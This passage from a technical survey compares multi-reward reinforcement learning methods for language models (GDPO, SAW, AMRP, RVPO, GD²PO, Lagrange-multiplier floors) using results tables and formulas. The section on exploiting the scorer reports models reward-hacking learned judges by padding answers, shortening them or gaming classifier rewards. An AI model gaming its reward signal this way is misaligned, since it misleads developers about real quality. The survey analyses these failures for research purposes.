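Their ablation results also seem quite noisy. Removing the progress factor P_k lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, although P_k hardly varies. It falls by less than 4% when a batch mean is 0.1 above the running mean, and by about 10% when the gap is 0.3. Most of the lost accuracy was on AIME, where the test ran each of the 30 problems 32 times and always took the model's most probable next token. The repeated runs should therefore give nearly identical answers, so the 9-point drop corresponds to fewer than three problems.

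AMRP's results were better on questions answered from retrieved passages, where both rewards improved. With Llama-3.1-8B, average correctness rose from 37.42 under fixed weights to 65.72, and the citation score rose from 81.00 to 85.39. Most of the correctness gain came from ELI5, where the score rose from 14.83 to 65.33. The same automatic checker scored training and test responses, so the model may have partly learned what the checker accepts.

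### The rules compared on two rewards

To see where the rules part ways, take two 0-or-1 rewards with equal stated weights. Half of all responses earn the first. The second is either rare, with a success rate of 2%, or nearly saturated, at 98%. The table gives the weight on the second reward, then the weight on the first, when each rule is applied to normalised advantages:

| Rule | Second reward at 2% | Second reward at 98% |
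|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Density rule (DARA), groups of four | 3.4 and 1 | 3.4 and 1 |
| SAW | 1.75 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 1.75 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.98 and 0.50 | 0.02 and 0.50 |
| AMRP, main maths settings, steady scores | 1.91 and 0.09 | 0.19 and 1.81 |

SAW's weights depend on the coefficient of variation, which for a 0-or-1 reward with success rate p is √((1 − p)/p). It is 1 when p is 50%, 7 when p is 2% and 1/7 when p is 98%, so the weight of a reward at 50% differs by a factor of seven from that of a reward at 2% or 98%.

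All the adaptive rules in the table favour the rare reward at 2%, SAW and AMRP more strongly than the density rule. The density rule gives the two rewards equal advantage energy, whereas SAW's ratio of seven gives the rare reward about four times the advantage energy of the common one.

At a 98% success rate, the density rule still multiplies the second reward by 3.4, because a group with one failure is as rare as a group with one success was before. SAW cuts the weight to 0.25, and SA-MRPO cuts it nearly to zero. The second reward is also seldom active, which reduces its contribution further. Under SAW, the first reward ends up with about 550 times as much energy as the second.

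The table omits DVAO because its weights differ from group to group. When both rewards vary within a group of four, their spreads are 0.43 or 0.5, so each reward gets a weight between 0.46 and 0.54. When only one reward varies, it gets a weight of 1. Like the density rule, DVAO treats a reward earned 2% of the time the same as one earned 98% of the time.

### Noise or unfinished learning

The rules set different weights at 98% because their designers interpret the last failures differently. He et al. argue that once a reward has nearly converged, the remaining differences between responses are random and interfere with rewards the model is still learning. Zheng et al. argue that the last failures show what the model still has to learn, and that they need more weight because they have become hard to find.

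Both descriptions can be right, depending on the reward. Small differences between an AI judge's scores may well be noise, but an exact length check doesn't make random errors. Zheng and colleagues' 7B model reached 99% compliance with the length limit in less than half as many steps under the density rule as under GDPO, which would be unlikely if the last failures were pure noise. Failures that can be learned from aren't necessarily worth the effort, but SAW and SA-MRPO cut the weight at 98% whether the last failures are dangerous or merely too long.

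A low coefficient of variation is also poor evidence that the model has mastered a reward. In Wang and colleagues' tool-calling runs with a 1.5B model, correctness ended near 1.8 on a scale that goes up to 3. Under SAW, a reward that levels off like this loses weight as the scores cluster, even though many calls are still wrong. SA-MRPO would treat it as about 80% saturated and reduce it to about a fifth of its stated weight.

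Rules that cut the weight of a well-learned reward raise it again if the behaviour slips. When the success rate drops from 98% to 90%, SAW's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and SA-MRPO's from 0.02 to 0.10. But the behaviour may then settle below the level the model could reach. This seems to have happened with AMRP on Qwen, where the format score was 70, compared with 94 under fixed weights. The token cutoff also contributed, because long attempts at hard problems reached it before the model could close its answer block, and so failed on both format and length.

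Zheng and colleagues list the formulas for SAW, SA-MRPO and the density rule side by side but ran only their own method. A direct comparison would require training the same model on the same rewards with each method, once with an exact checker and once with a noisy judge.

### Rival methods in one code base

Zheng and colleagues did re-run two other methods, DVAO and GD²PO-Hard, a version of the method that discards responses on which the rewards disagree. They changed only the rule for combining rewards. The maths columns give the share of answers at step 50 that were both correct and within the length limit:

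| Method | Tools 1.5B: accuracy | Tools 1.5B: format | Tools 3B: accuracy | Tools 3B: format | Maths 1.5B | Maths 4B | Maths 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed-reward GRPO | 48.46% | 81.01% | 52.57% | 88.76% | 44.69% | 60.48% | 56.74% |
| GDPO | 50.37% | 97.11% | 53.66% | 96.57% | 43.47% | 59.19% | 56.48% |
| DVAO | 48.64% | 93.52% | 54.22% | 97.04% | 44.57% | 60.34% | 57.53% |
| GD²PO-Hard | 50.13% | 95.52% | 53.90% | 97.00% | 43.45% | 59.16% | 56.35% |
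| DARA, positive-only | 50.59% | 97.90% | 53.63% | 96.50% | 45.14% | 59.68% | 57.83% |

In every column except format, the best and worst methods are within about two points of each other, and no method leads in every column. DVAO ranks first on the 3B tool-calling model but nearly last in accuracy on the 1.5B one. GD²PO-Hard never ranks first, and on maths it is within 0.2 points of GDPO on all three models.

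DVAO's results fit the identity fairly well. On maths, its accuracy alone is within 0.8 points of the plain sum's on every model. On the 1.5B tool-calling model, its accuracy is almost the same as the plain sum's, but its format score is 12.5 points higher. One might expect this from a method that gives relatively more weight to groups where only format varies.

Jiang and colleagues had reported much larger leads for DVAO over GDPO. On maths, the leads were about 29 and 33 points because GDPO collapsed in their runs. GDPO didn't collapse in the re-runs, where DVAO's lead in accuracy was 0.6 to 1.5 points. Zheng and colleagues discarded groups whose responses all had the same total reward, as Liu and colleagues had done. This adds some support to the suggestion that the lack of such filtering contributed to the collapse, though the models and batch sizes also differed.

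In Jiang and colleagues' tool-calling experiments, DVAO led GDPO by 3.9 points on the 3B model and 2.9 on the 7B model. When Zheng and colleagues re-ran the comparison, DVAO led by 0.6 points on the 3B model and trailed by 1.7 on the 1.5B model. Their setup put DVAO at some disadvantage because DVAO, like the plain sum, is sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Jiang and colleagues had put both rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, while Zheng and colleagues let correctness range from −3 to 3. Zheng and colleagues also used groups of four, the size at which Jiang and colleagues expected problems.

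### What happens to the developer's priorities

Fixed weights keep the trade-off between rewards the same throughout training. Under an adaptive rule, the trade-off depends on the model's current performance. With SAW and no further adjustment, a safety reward at 98% gets one-seventh the weight of a style reward at 50%, although nobody decided that style matters more.

The final model also changes, because training no longer aims at the highest weighted sum. Leaving normalisation aside, SA-MRPO with γ = 1 pushes the model to reduce

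$$\sum_k w_k(1-s_k)^2$$

since the slope of each term is proportional to 1 − s_k. Squaring penalises one large shortfall more than two moderate ones.

This can be an advantage. In the earlier example of a Pareto front that bends inward, model A was 90% correct and 10% short, B was the reverse, and C managed 40% on both. No fixed weights could make C the best choice. With equal weights, the squared shortfalls come to 0.82 for A and B and 0.72 for C, so C wins. This supports Lu and colleagues' claim that changing the weights can reach trade-offs that a fixed sum misses. (Sending half the prompts to A and half to B would score 0.50, better still.)

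But AMRP prioritises balanced scores, and the developer may not share that priority. Its shortfall factor compares each reward's mean with the average across all the rewards, which pushes the scores towards one another. On Qwen, fixed weights gave scores of 38, 94 and 94, while AMRP gave 61, 70 and 69. Accuracy and format scores have no natural common scale, so there is no particular reason for them to be equal.

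All four of these score-based methods let developers set priorities. DVAO and SA-MRPO include the developer's weight w_k in the formula, AMRP has the prior a_k, and He and colleagues suggest multiplying SAW's weights by a priority α_k. Because the coefficient of variation doesn't depend on scale, α_k doesn't affect SAW's own calculation.

These multipliers let a developer favor some rewards over others again, but they don't fix the ratio between the rewards' weights. To give safety at 98% the same weight as style at 50%, a developer using SAW would need to set safety's α to 7. If safety then fell to 50%, it would have seven times the weight of style. The developer may want that for safety, but would have to work out such shifts in advance for every reward.

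Yuan and colleagues tested priors on maths by giving accuracy twice the weight of format and of length:

| Use of the 2:1:1 preference | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 |
| AMRP, starting weights only | 57.39 | 78.13 | 76.88 |
| AMRP, permanent prior | 60.19 | 69.83 | 68.74 |
| AMRP, no preference | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 |

They conclude that priors and adaptation complement each other, since the permanent prior beats the other two uses of the same ratio. But AMRP with no preference did just as well on all three criteria, so the prior made no visible difference. The shortfall factor may counteract the prior, because when the prior raises accuracy, accuracy's shortfall shrinks and its adaptive weight falls. Each setting was run only once, so chance is an equally good explanation.

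None of the four formulas sets a minimum weight for a reward. For a requirement such as safety, a minimum would be easier to reason about than a multiplier, because it would hold however well the model was doing.

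## Conditions, soft minimums and limits in place of a plain sum

Every weighted sum lets a high score on one reward compensate for failure on another. At equal weights, a short wrong answer scores as much as a long correct one. With a larger weight on correctness, a wrong answer loses more reward, but over a whole batch, a big enough gain in brevity can still outweigh a small loss of accuracy. GDPO allows the same compensation because it also ends with a sum. Montero and colleagues call the result constraint neglect. Adjusting the weights during training changes how much of one reward is needed to offset a loss in another, whereas the methods below restrict when such offsetting can happen.

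### Conditional rewards

A conditional reward counts only if the response also scores at least t on a more important reward:

$$\tilde r_k=r_k\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,r_l\ge t\,]$$

where r_l is the more important reward, and the last factor is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Liu and colleagues tried this on the length reward in mathematics. The reward was then 1 only for answers that were both correct and within 4,000 tokens, so wrong answers got 0, however short they were. The table shows the effect on a group with one short correct answer, one long correct answer and two short wrong ones. The GDPO advantages in the table are the values before the batch step.

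| Response | GRPO, plain length reward | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, plain length reward | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | +1.50 | +1.31 | +1.37 | +2.37 |
| Correct, long | −0.50 | +0.26 | −0.63 | +0.37 |
| Wrong, short (two of these) | −0.50 | −0.78 | −0.37 | −1.37 |

With the plain length reward, GDPO discourages the long correct answer more than any other. With the conditional length reward, both methods reinforce that answer and discourage the wrong ones.

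Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with each version:

| Length reward | Method | AIME: accuracy | AIME: overlong | Five benchmarks: accuracy | Five benchmarks: overlong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| Plain | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| Plain | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| Conditional | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
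| Conditional | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% | 4.9% |

GDPO with the conditional reward was the only combination that beat the untrained model on AIME. The early drop in the correctness reward, which was large with the plain length reward, nearly disappeared. The AIME gain amounts to one or two problems, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, but GDPO also gained 1.9 points on AMC and 1.1 on OlympiadBench. It lost 0.4 on Minerva and stayed level on MATH.

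With the conditional length reward, the model broke the length limit more often, mostly on hard problems. If no response to a problem is correct, this reward is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from the group, whereas with the plain length reward it would still have learned to be brief. GRPO lost more control over length than GDPO, probably because the conditional reward has a smaller standard deviation than the correctness reward. If 8 of 16 responses are correct and only 2 of those are short, the standard deviations are 0.50 for correctness and 0.33 for length. Summing the rewards, as GRPO does, then gives length two-thirds as much influence as correctness, while GDPO gives them equal influence.

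Liu and colleagues also found that changing the weight had a more predictable effect with the conditional reward. As they lowered its weight from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong answers rose steadily on both MATH and AIME. With the plain length reward, that share had barely changed until the weight reached 0.25. One likely reason is that the plain reward saturates at almost any weight. A model can earn the conditional reward only when it answers correctly, so on hard problems that reward keeps varying.

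A condition also makes a reward rarer. Suppose half of a model's responses are short, whether or not they are correct. With 16 responses per group, the plain length reward is active in almost every group. If the model solves a problem only 2% of the time, it earns the conditional reward 1% of the time, and that reward is active in 15% of groups. Such a model gets almost no feedback on length until it becomes more accurate. Once nearly all responses are short, the conditional reward is almost a copy of the correctness reward. It is then often active, but mostly because responses differ in correctness rather than length.

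The choice of which reward gets the condition matters too. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, to answer questions about where things are in a picture. After training on accuracy and format alone, the model's written reasoning contradicted its final answer 26.1% of the time. In one example it reasoned its way to "lamp" and then answered "box". They tried two ways of adding a judge's verdict on consistency to the summed reward, each alongside a reward for marking the right regions of the image:

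| Reward for accuracy and consistency | Accuracy | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy counts only if the reasoning is consistent | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Accuracy always counts, with a bonus if the reasoning is also consistent | 65.0% | 4.2% |

The version with the bonus did better on both measures. A condition on the main reward removes credit for partial success, so correct but flawed responses get no more reward than failures.

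The same problem appears in a driving experiment in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark's score falls to zero if the planned route causes a collision, leaves the road, goes the wrong way or runs a red light. Training a 3B model directly on that score lowered the model's score from 0.651 to 0.612. Girgis and colleagues attribute the drop to the sparse signal.

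### A soft minimum

A developer who wants every requirement met could score each response by its worst reward. The difficulty is that all the other rewards then give no signal. Reward-Variance Policy Optimization (RVPO), by Montero and colleagues, is a compromise between the worst reward and the average. It normalises each reward within the group, as GDPO does. If Z_1 to Z_K are one response's normalised rewards, its advantage is

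$$A=-\frac{1}{k}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{-kZ_j}\Big)$$

The index j runs over the rewards, and k is a constant called the risk coefficient. The exponential gives low values of Z more weight, and a larger k strengthens this effect. The formula approaches the plain average, which is GDPO, as k approaches zero, and the minimum as k grows without limit.

Take two responses with the same average. One has normalised rewards of 1.5 and −0.5, and the other has 0.5 on both:

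| Risk coefficient k | Uneven response (1.5, −0.5) | Even response (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (average) | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | +0.26 | +0.50 |
| 1 | +0.07 | +0.50 |
| 2 | −0.16 | +0.50 |
| Infinite (minimum) | −0.50 | +0.50 |

At k = 1, a small improvement in the uneven response's weaker reward raises the response's advantage about seven times as much as the same improvement in the stronger one. The weighting therefore differs between responses, unlike the adaptive weights in the previous section. For small k, the formula is close to the average of the response's rewards minus k/2 times their variance. Montero and colleagues also tested that simpler expression with a fixed penalty.

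The formula does not rank the rewards. In the maths group above, with the plain length reward and k = 1, the long correct answer gets −0.90 and each short wrong one gets −0.40. The soft minimum gives the long answer the lowest score because only that answer broke the length limit, which makes its normalised length reward the lowest value in the group. This is the wrong order for a developer who cares most about correctness, and the opposite of what the conditional reward produces.

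The method is better suited to a list of requirements of similar importance, such as the 5 to 17 marking criteria in Montero and colleagues' medical training. They raised k from 0.5 to 2.0 over the course of each run. These are HealthBench scores averaged over five training runs:

| Method | 3B: best | 3B: end | 7B: best | 7B: end | 14B: best | 14B: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
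| One overall score from the judge | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Minimum | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Average minus variance | 0.172 | 0.023 | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Soft minimum | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

At 14B, the soft minimum's best checkpoints averaged 0.254, compared with 0.207 for GDPO, a gap of about three standard errors. The soft minimum led the minimum and the single overall score by only about 0.01, which could be chance. At 7B, the variance penalty matched the soft minimum at their best checkpoints, and both the variance penalty and the single overall score were slightly better than the soft minimum at the end of training. The soft minimum's clearest benefit is that, at all three sizes, it lost less of its gains late in training than GDPO did.

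Montero and colleagues chose the schedule for k by trying 11 settings once each on the 7B model, with no separate development set. Final scores ranged from 0.204 for the chosen schedule to zero for one that started at 1.0 instead of 0.5. Over five runs, the chosen schedule had an average final score of 0.152, so its first result was partly luck. The 14B comparison is more convincing because they used the same schedule unchanged. GDPO might also have closed part of the gap if it had used the criteria's stated priorities. The single 7B run that did so finished slightly above the soft minimum's 0.204.

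The balance between skills did change. With 7B models, GDPO's best checkpoints scored 43.1% on HealthBench's measure of communication quality but only 12.3% on completeness. In single runs, the soft minimum improved accuracy, completeness and context awareness, but somewhat reduced communication quality and instruction following.

On tool calling, with only two rewards, the soft minimum and GDPO both reached 71.9% accuracy on the 1.5B model. On the 3B model they reached 80.4% and 80.7%, a difference within the usual variation between runs. The 1.5B model learned the format more reliably with the soft minimum, while with GDPO its compliance levelled off before becoming complete. Montero and colleagues acknowledge that a formula that concentrates on the lowest score can favour a reward that is low because its judge is unreliable.

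### Discarding responses on which the rewards disagree

GDPO gives a response little or no advantage when a good score on one reward cancels a bad score on another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, argue that such responses dilute the training signal, and remove them. (This is Haotian Liu's team at Alibaba, not the NVIDIA team behind GDPO.)

Their method, GD²PO, computes a separate advantage for each reward and then applies one of two filters. The hard filter drops a response if any two of its advantages have opposite signs. The softer filter measures how much of the signal survives the addition:

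$$\text{SNR}_j=\frac{\big|\sum_k w_kA_{k,j}\big|}{\sum_k |w_kA_{k,j}|}$$

The ratio is 1 if all the advantages agree and 0 if they cancel completely. Training keeps only the responses above a threshold, usually 0.8. At that threshold, if two equally weighted rewards disagree, training keeps a response only when one advantage is more than nine times as large as the other.

Finally, GD²PO multiplies every remaining advantage by the share of the group's responses that passed the filter. If one response in four passes, its advantage shrinks to a quarter of its size. The justification is that an update based on few responses is less reliable.

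Haotian Liu and colleagues tested both filters on tool calling with the API-Bank benchmark. The two-reward version scored correctness and the length of the reasoning, with longer reasoning earning more up to 512 words. The three-reward version added format. The figures are the average accuracy and standard deviation over five runs:

| Rewards | Model | GRPO | GDPO | Hard filter | Softer filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
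| Two | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% ± 3.2 | 50.9% ± 6.4 | 53.0% ± 4.0 | 52.4% ± 3.2 |
| Two | Qwen2.5-3B | 61.2% ± 1.0 | 61.6% ± 2.0 | 62.9% ± 1.6 | 62.4% ± 2.0 |
| Two | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1% ± 3.1 | 55.4% ± 2.0 | 58.8% ± 5.0 | 58.8% ± 5.1 |
| Three | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.8% ± 8.0 | 55.3% ± 2.6 | 54.5% ± 3.1 | 56.0% ± 2.2 |
| Three | Qwen2.5-3B | 60.4% ± 3.1 | 60.5% ± 3.1 | 60.8% ± 2.6 | 61.0% ± 1.4 |
| Three | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9% ± 2.0 | 60.7% ± 2.0 | 61.4% ± 1.4 | 62.8% ± 3.0 |

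The softer filter beats GDPO in all six rows and the hard filter in five, but mostly by less than one standard deviation. No single row is convincing, but the consistency suggests a small real gain. When Zheng and colleagues re-ran the hard filter, its results stayed close to GDPO's. With three rewards, the hard filter does worse than the softer one, presumably because a third reward gives each response more chances to fail.

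The results on helpfulness and harmlessness are more consistent. With Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the hard filter beat GDPO on both rewards on all three sets of test prompts. The overall averages were 5.81 against 5.76 for Llama and 5.70 against 5.60 for Qwen. The same reward models supplied the training and test scores.

Filtering should help most with shortcuts. In the earlier example of shortcut lock-in, three short, well-formatted wrong answers together had a larger advantage than the one correct answer. The hard filter would drop all three because they score above average on format and length but below average on accuracy, so the update would favour only the correct answer.

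In other groups, the filter discards the responses the model most needs to learn from. In the tool-calling example from earlier sections, two responses make the right call in the wrong format, and a third uses the right format for a wrong call. The hard filter drops all three, leaving only the fourth response, which is wrong on both counts, so the update can only discourage that one. When a format is rare, most correct calls in any group where the format reward is active will be badly formatted, and the filter will drop them.

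Filtering loses the most when the model needs to learn how to resolve a conflict between rewards. Suppose every response to a dangerous request is either helpful and harmful or harmless and unhelpful. The hard filter drops the whole group, so the model learns nothing about which kind to prefer. Giving harmlessness a larger weight doesn't help, because the weights don't affect the signs. With the softer filter, the weight would have to be more than nine times as large before these responses counted at all. With GDPO, the developer's weights would determine which kind the model learns to prefer. In Haotian Liu and colleagues' runs, this kind of conflict lasted throughout training, but in some of the tool-calling runs it quickly faded.

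Another of their experiments gives some indication of how useful the discarded responses are. They ranked the responses to each prompt by the signal ratio and trained Qwen2.5-3B on only the better or only the worse half. Accuracy was 61.8% with the better half, 60.7% with the worse half, and 61.6% with GDPO on all responses. The most conflicted responses were therefore slightly less useful, but training on them alone lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point compared with training on all responses.

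### Limits enforced by a multiplier

Instead of asking how much a reward is worth, a developer can ask for a minimum. The aim is then to maximise one reward while keeping the average of another at or above a floor τ:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r_1]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[r_2]\ge\tau$$

The standard way to train for this gives r_2 a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts it after every batch:

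$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,\big(\tau-\text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(r_2)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the model is below the floor and falls once the model is above it, but never goes below zero. Kancheti and colleagues also cap the multiplier at 5.

The approach comes from an older field, constrained reinforcement learning. Girgis and colleagues name two 2023 works that brought it to language models. Dai and colleagues, in *Safe RLHF*, maximised a learned reward subject to limits on a safety cost. Moskovitz and colleagues set thresholds on the parts of a composite reward, so that training wouldn't push any part beyond the point where higher scores stopped meaning better text. Both works came before GRPO was widely used.

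In GRPO, if the code adds the rewards before normalising, the multiplier's effective weight is λσ_2/σ_sum, by the identity for effective weights. A multiplier on a requirement that rarely varies may then have little effect. Raising the multiplier also changes σ_sum, and therefore the effective weight of every other reward. For these reasons, Girgis et al. and Kancheti et al. both normalise each reward first and apply the multipliers to the advantages.

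In the driving experiment, Girgis and colleagues set a floor of 99% on avoiding collisions, on staying on the road and on driving in the right direction. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities:

| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | Stays on road, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| GRPO on the all-or-nothing score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% |
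| Fixed weights chosen by hand | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| Floors, rewards added first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Floors, rewards normalised first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| Floors, using PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

The row for fixed weights also normalises each reward first. The floors gave much better results than fixed weights, even though the hand-chosen weights already put 80% of the total on staying on the road. When the rewards were added first, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, but the model still fell well short. None of the runs reached 99% on that requirement. The multiplier pushes the model towards a floor of this kind but doesn't guarantee that the model reaches it.

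Girgis and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Here they made brevity the reward to maximise and put floors on correctness, on format and on giving a whole number as the answer:

| Model size | GDPO: correct | GDPO: tokens | GRPO with floors: correct | GRPO with floors: tokens | PPO with floors: correct | PPO with floors: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
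| 1.5B | 62.9% | 297 | 71.2% | 293 | 60.4% | 347 |
| 3B | 77.0% | 330 | 80.2% | 350 | 64.2% | 753 |
| 7B | 76.8% | 127 | 88.7% | 257 | 89.1% | 328 |

At 1.5B, the floors improved correctness by 8 points with answers of the same length. At 7B, the gain was 12 points but the answers were twice as long, so it may only reflect a different trade-off between correctness and length. GDPO with a smaller weight on length might have matched that result, but Girgis and colleagues don't report such a run.

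Kancheti and colleagues' experiment separates the effect of the multiplier from that of normalising. They set floors of 95% on consistent reasoning and on accurate descriptions of the image, and 70% on marking the right regions. They measured the first two only on correct answers, since a model could otherwise meet those floors with wrong answers that had consistent reasoning and accurate descriptions.

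| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Extra rewards with multipliers fixed at 1 | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Extra rewards with adjustable multipliers | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Fixed multipliers are ordinary weights, so this middle row is essentially GDPO with four rewards. It accounts for nearly all the improvement in consistency and more than half the gain in accuracy. The results have no error bars, and the last 0.8 points could be chance.

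The multiplier for consistency could also change only slowly. With a step size of 0.05, a batch at 75% consistency raises it by 0.01, and a perfect batch lowers it by only 0.0025, so it needs at least 400 steps to fall from its starting value of 1 to zero. The multiplier for accurate descriptions may instead have kept rising. The trained model's descriptions were accurate 86.0% of the time on the benchmarks, up from 72.7% but well below the 95% floor. If the shortfall in training was similar, that multiplier would have risen from 1 to the cap of 5 in about 900 steps.

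### Choosing a threshold instead of a weight

A weight sets how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another, and a developer has to train a model to find out what behaviour it produces. A threshold such as "at least 99% of responses in the right format" specifies the behaviour directly. It means the same thing for a 1.5B model and a 7B model, and anyone can check whether the trained model meets it. The developer doesn't know in advance how much the threshold will reduce the other rewards. The final size of the multiplier gives some idea, since a large one means that the threshold was hard to meet.

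Floors work best for rewards of 0 or 1, whose average is a rate. A floor of 8 out of 10 on a judge's score is only as meaningful as the judge's scale. Setting a floor too high also does more damage than setting a weight somewhat too large, because the multiplier keeps rising until it reaches its cap or the requirement outweighs all the other rewards.

Improvement above the floor eventually earns no more reward. In a small simulation by Girgis and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid with a limit of 1% on stepping in lava, and its violation rate rose towards that limit during training. This is sensible for a length limit, since the model gains freedom where it needs it, but with a safety requirement the developer should expect about as many failures as the threshold allows.

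Thresholds can also select trade-offs that fixed weights can't single out. In the earlier example, model A (90% correct, 10% short), model B (10% correct, 90% short) and all their mixtures tie at equal weights. Requiring at least 40% short answers selects one mixture, in which A answers five-eighths of the prompts, B answers three-eighths, and 60% of the answers are correct. In practice, the multiplier may oscillate around the value where A and B tie, so that the model alternates between them instead of settling on the mixture.

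A floor applies to an average, so success on some prompts can still offset failure on others. If 5% of prompts are dangerous requests, a model that answers all of them harmfully and is safe everywhere else meets a 95% floor on safety. Conditional rewards and the soft minimum avoid this problem because they score each response separately. A developer who uses a floor can avoid it by measuring safety only on the dangerous requests, much as Kancheti and colleagues measured consistency only on correct answers.

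## Mixing learned preference scores with verifiable rewards

Most of the rewards discussed so far come from programs that check responses exactly. Adding a learned preference reward to these changes which groups give a training signal and lets the model earn reward from the preference scorer's mistakes.

### How a preference score behaves in a sum

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe the usual way to build a preference reward. Annotators or an automated judge compare pairs of responses, and developers train a model to give the better response in each pair a higher score. The training normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that response a beats response b:

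$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_b)}}$$

A gap of 1 between two preference scores means that the higher-scoring response is preferred 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change these percentages, so the zero point is arbitrary. This does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group mean. The size of the gaps matters more, and it depends on the training pairs: a model trained on clear-cut pairs learns larger gaps than one trained on close calls. If the preference scores in a group of four responses have a standard deviation of 1.5 and only one response is correct, the preference reward has about 3.5 times the effective weight of correctness at equal stated weights.

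Two scores on a continuous scale almost never tie, so a preference reward is active in nearly every group. A correctness reward with a 2% success rate is active in only 7.8% of groups of four. After per-reward normalisation, the preference reward therefore has about 13 times as much advantage energy. With groups of 16 the ratio falls to 3.6. (An AI judge that gives whole-number grades produces more ties, so its density is somewhat lower.)

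Under summed-reward GRPO, the preference score alone determines the update in the 92% of groups of four that tie on correctness, however small the score's weight. If all four answers to a maths problem are wrong, training reinforces the one with the highest preference score. Discarding groups with identical totals doesn't prevent this, because the preference scores make the totals differ.

### Exploiting the scorer

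A program that counts tokens is as accurate at the end of training as at the start. A preference model may not be, because it is most reliable on responses like those in its training data, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that the preference model overrates.

Extra length is a common way to do this. In *How2Everything* (2026), researchers trained models to write how-to instructions. They used a pass-or-fail reward from a judge, along with a format check and a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. The references average 97 tokens. The runs without the length reward were preliminary ones:

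| Model | Length reward | Benchmark score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 43.52 | 98 |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 54.41 | 130 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 48.62 | 97 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 67.00 | 149 |

The paper calls the extra length verbosity hacking, but some of the added text may contain useful steps. We can't tell from the score alone how much of the 18-point difference for the larger model is real.

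A single judge can give conflicting verdicts. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared answers to research questions from an untrained model and from one trained on rubric rewards, and preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs. When the same judge applied a criterion against repetition and unhelpful material, the trained model's preferred answers passed at most 1% of the time, compared with 35–42% for the untrained model. The trained model's answers were longer but more complete, with coverage up from 51.8 to 62.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the added completeness more weight than the extra length, but a second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, did not.

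A model can exploit other judges by saying less. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) rewarded a model only for avoiding unsupported statements. In early runs with an 8B model, responses became much shorter within a few steps, because a short answer contains fewer sentences that could be wrong. On Qwen3-4B, this reward improved factual grounding fastest, but the answers covered no more of what the prompt asked for than the untrained model's did. Rewards that also scored coverage kept coverage closer to its original level, but grounding improved more slowly. The paper also gave very short answers a fixed penalty without running the judge.

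In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026), a model trained on maths with a learned classifier in place of an answer check. The model learned to earn the classifier's reward much more easily than the verifiable one, but its responses shrank sharply at about the time its training reward peaked. Penalising responses with a length below 200 raised the best validation accuracy by 4.7%, to 3.8% above the run with the answer check.

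A verifiable reward that is easy to compute can therefore keep the model from exploiting a known weakness in a judge. The developer has to know which weakness to target, though, since a penalty on long answers would have made these last two problems worse.

### DeepSeek-R1's recipe

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek combined its rewards. Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025.

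DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with equally weighted rewards for accuracy and format. DeepSeek used no preference models because it had found that policies learn to exploit them during long training. R1-Zero reasoned well but sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language.

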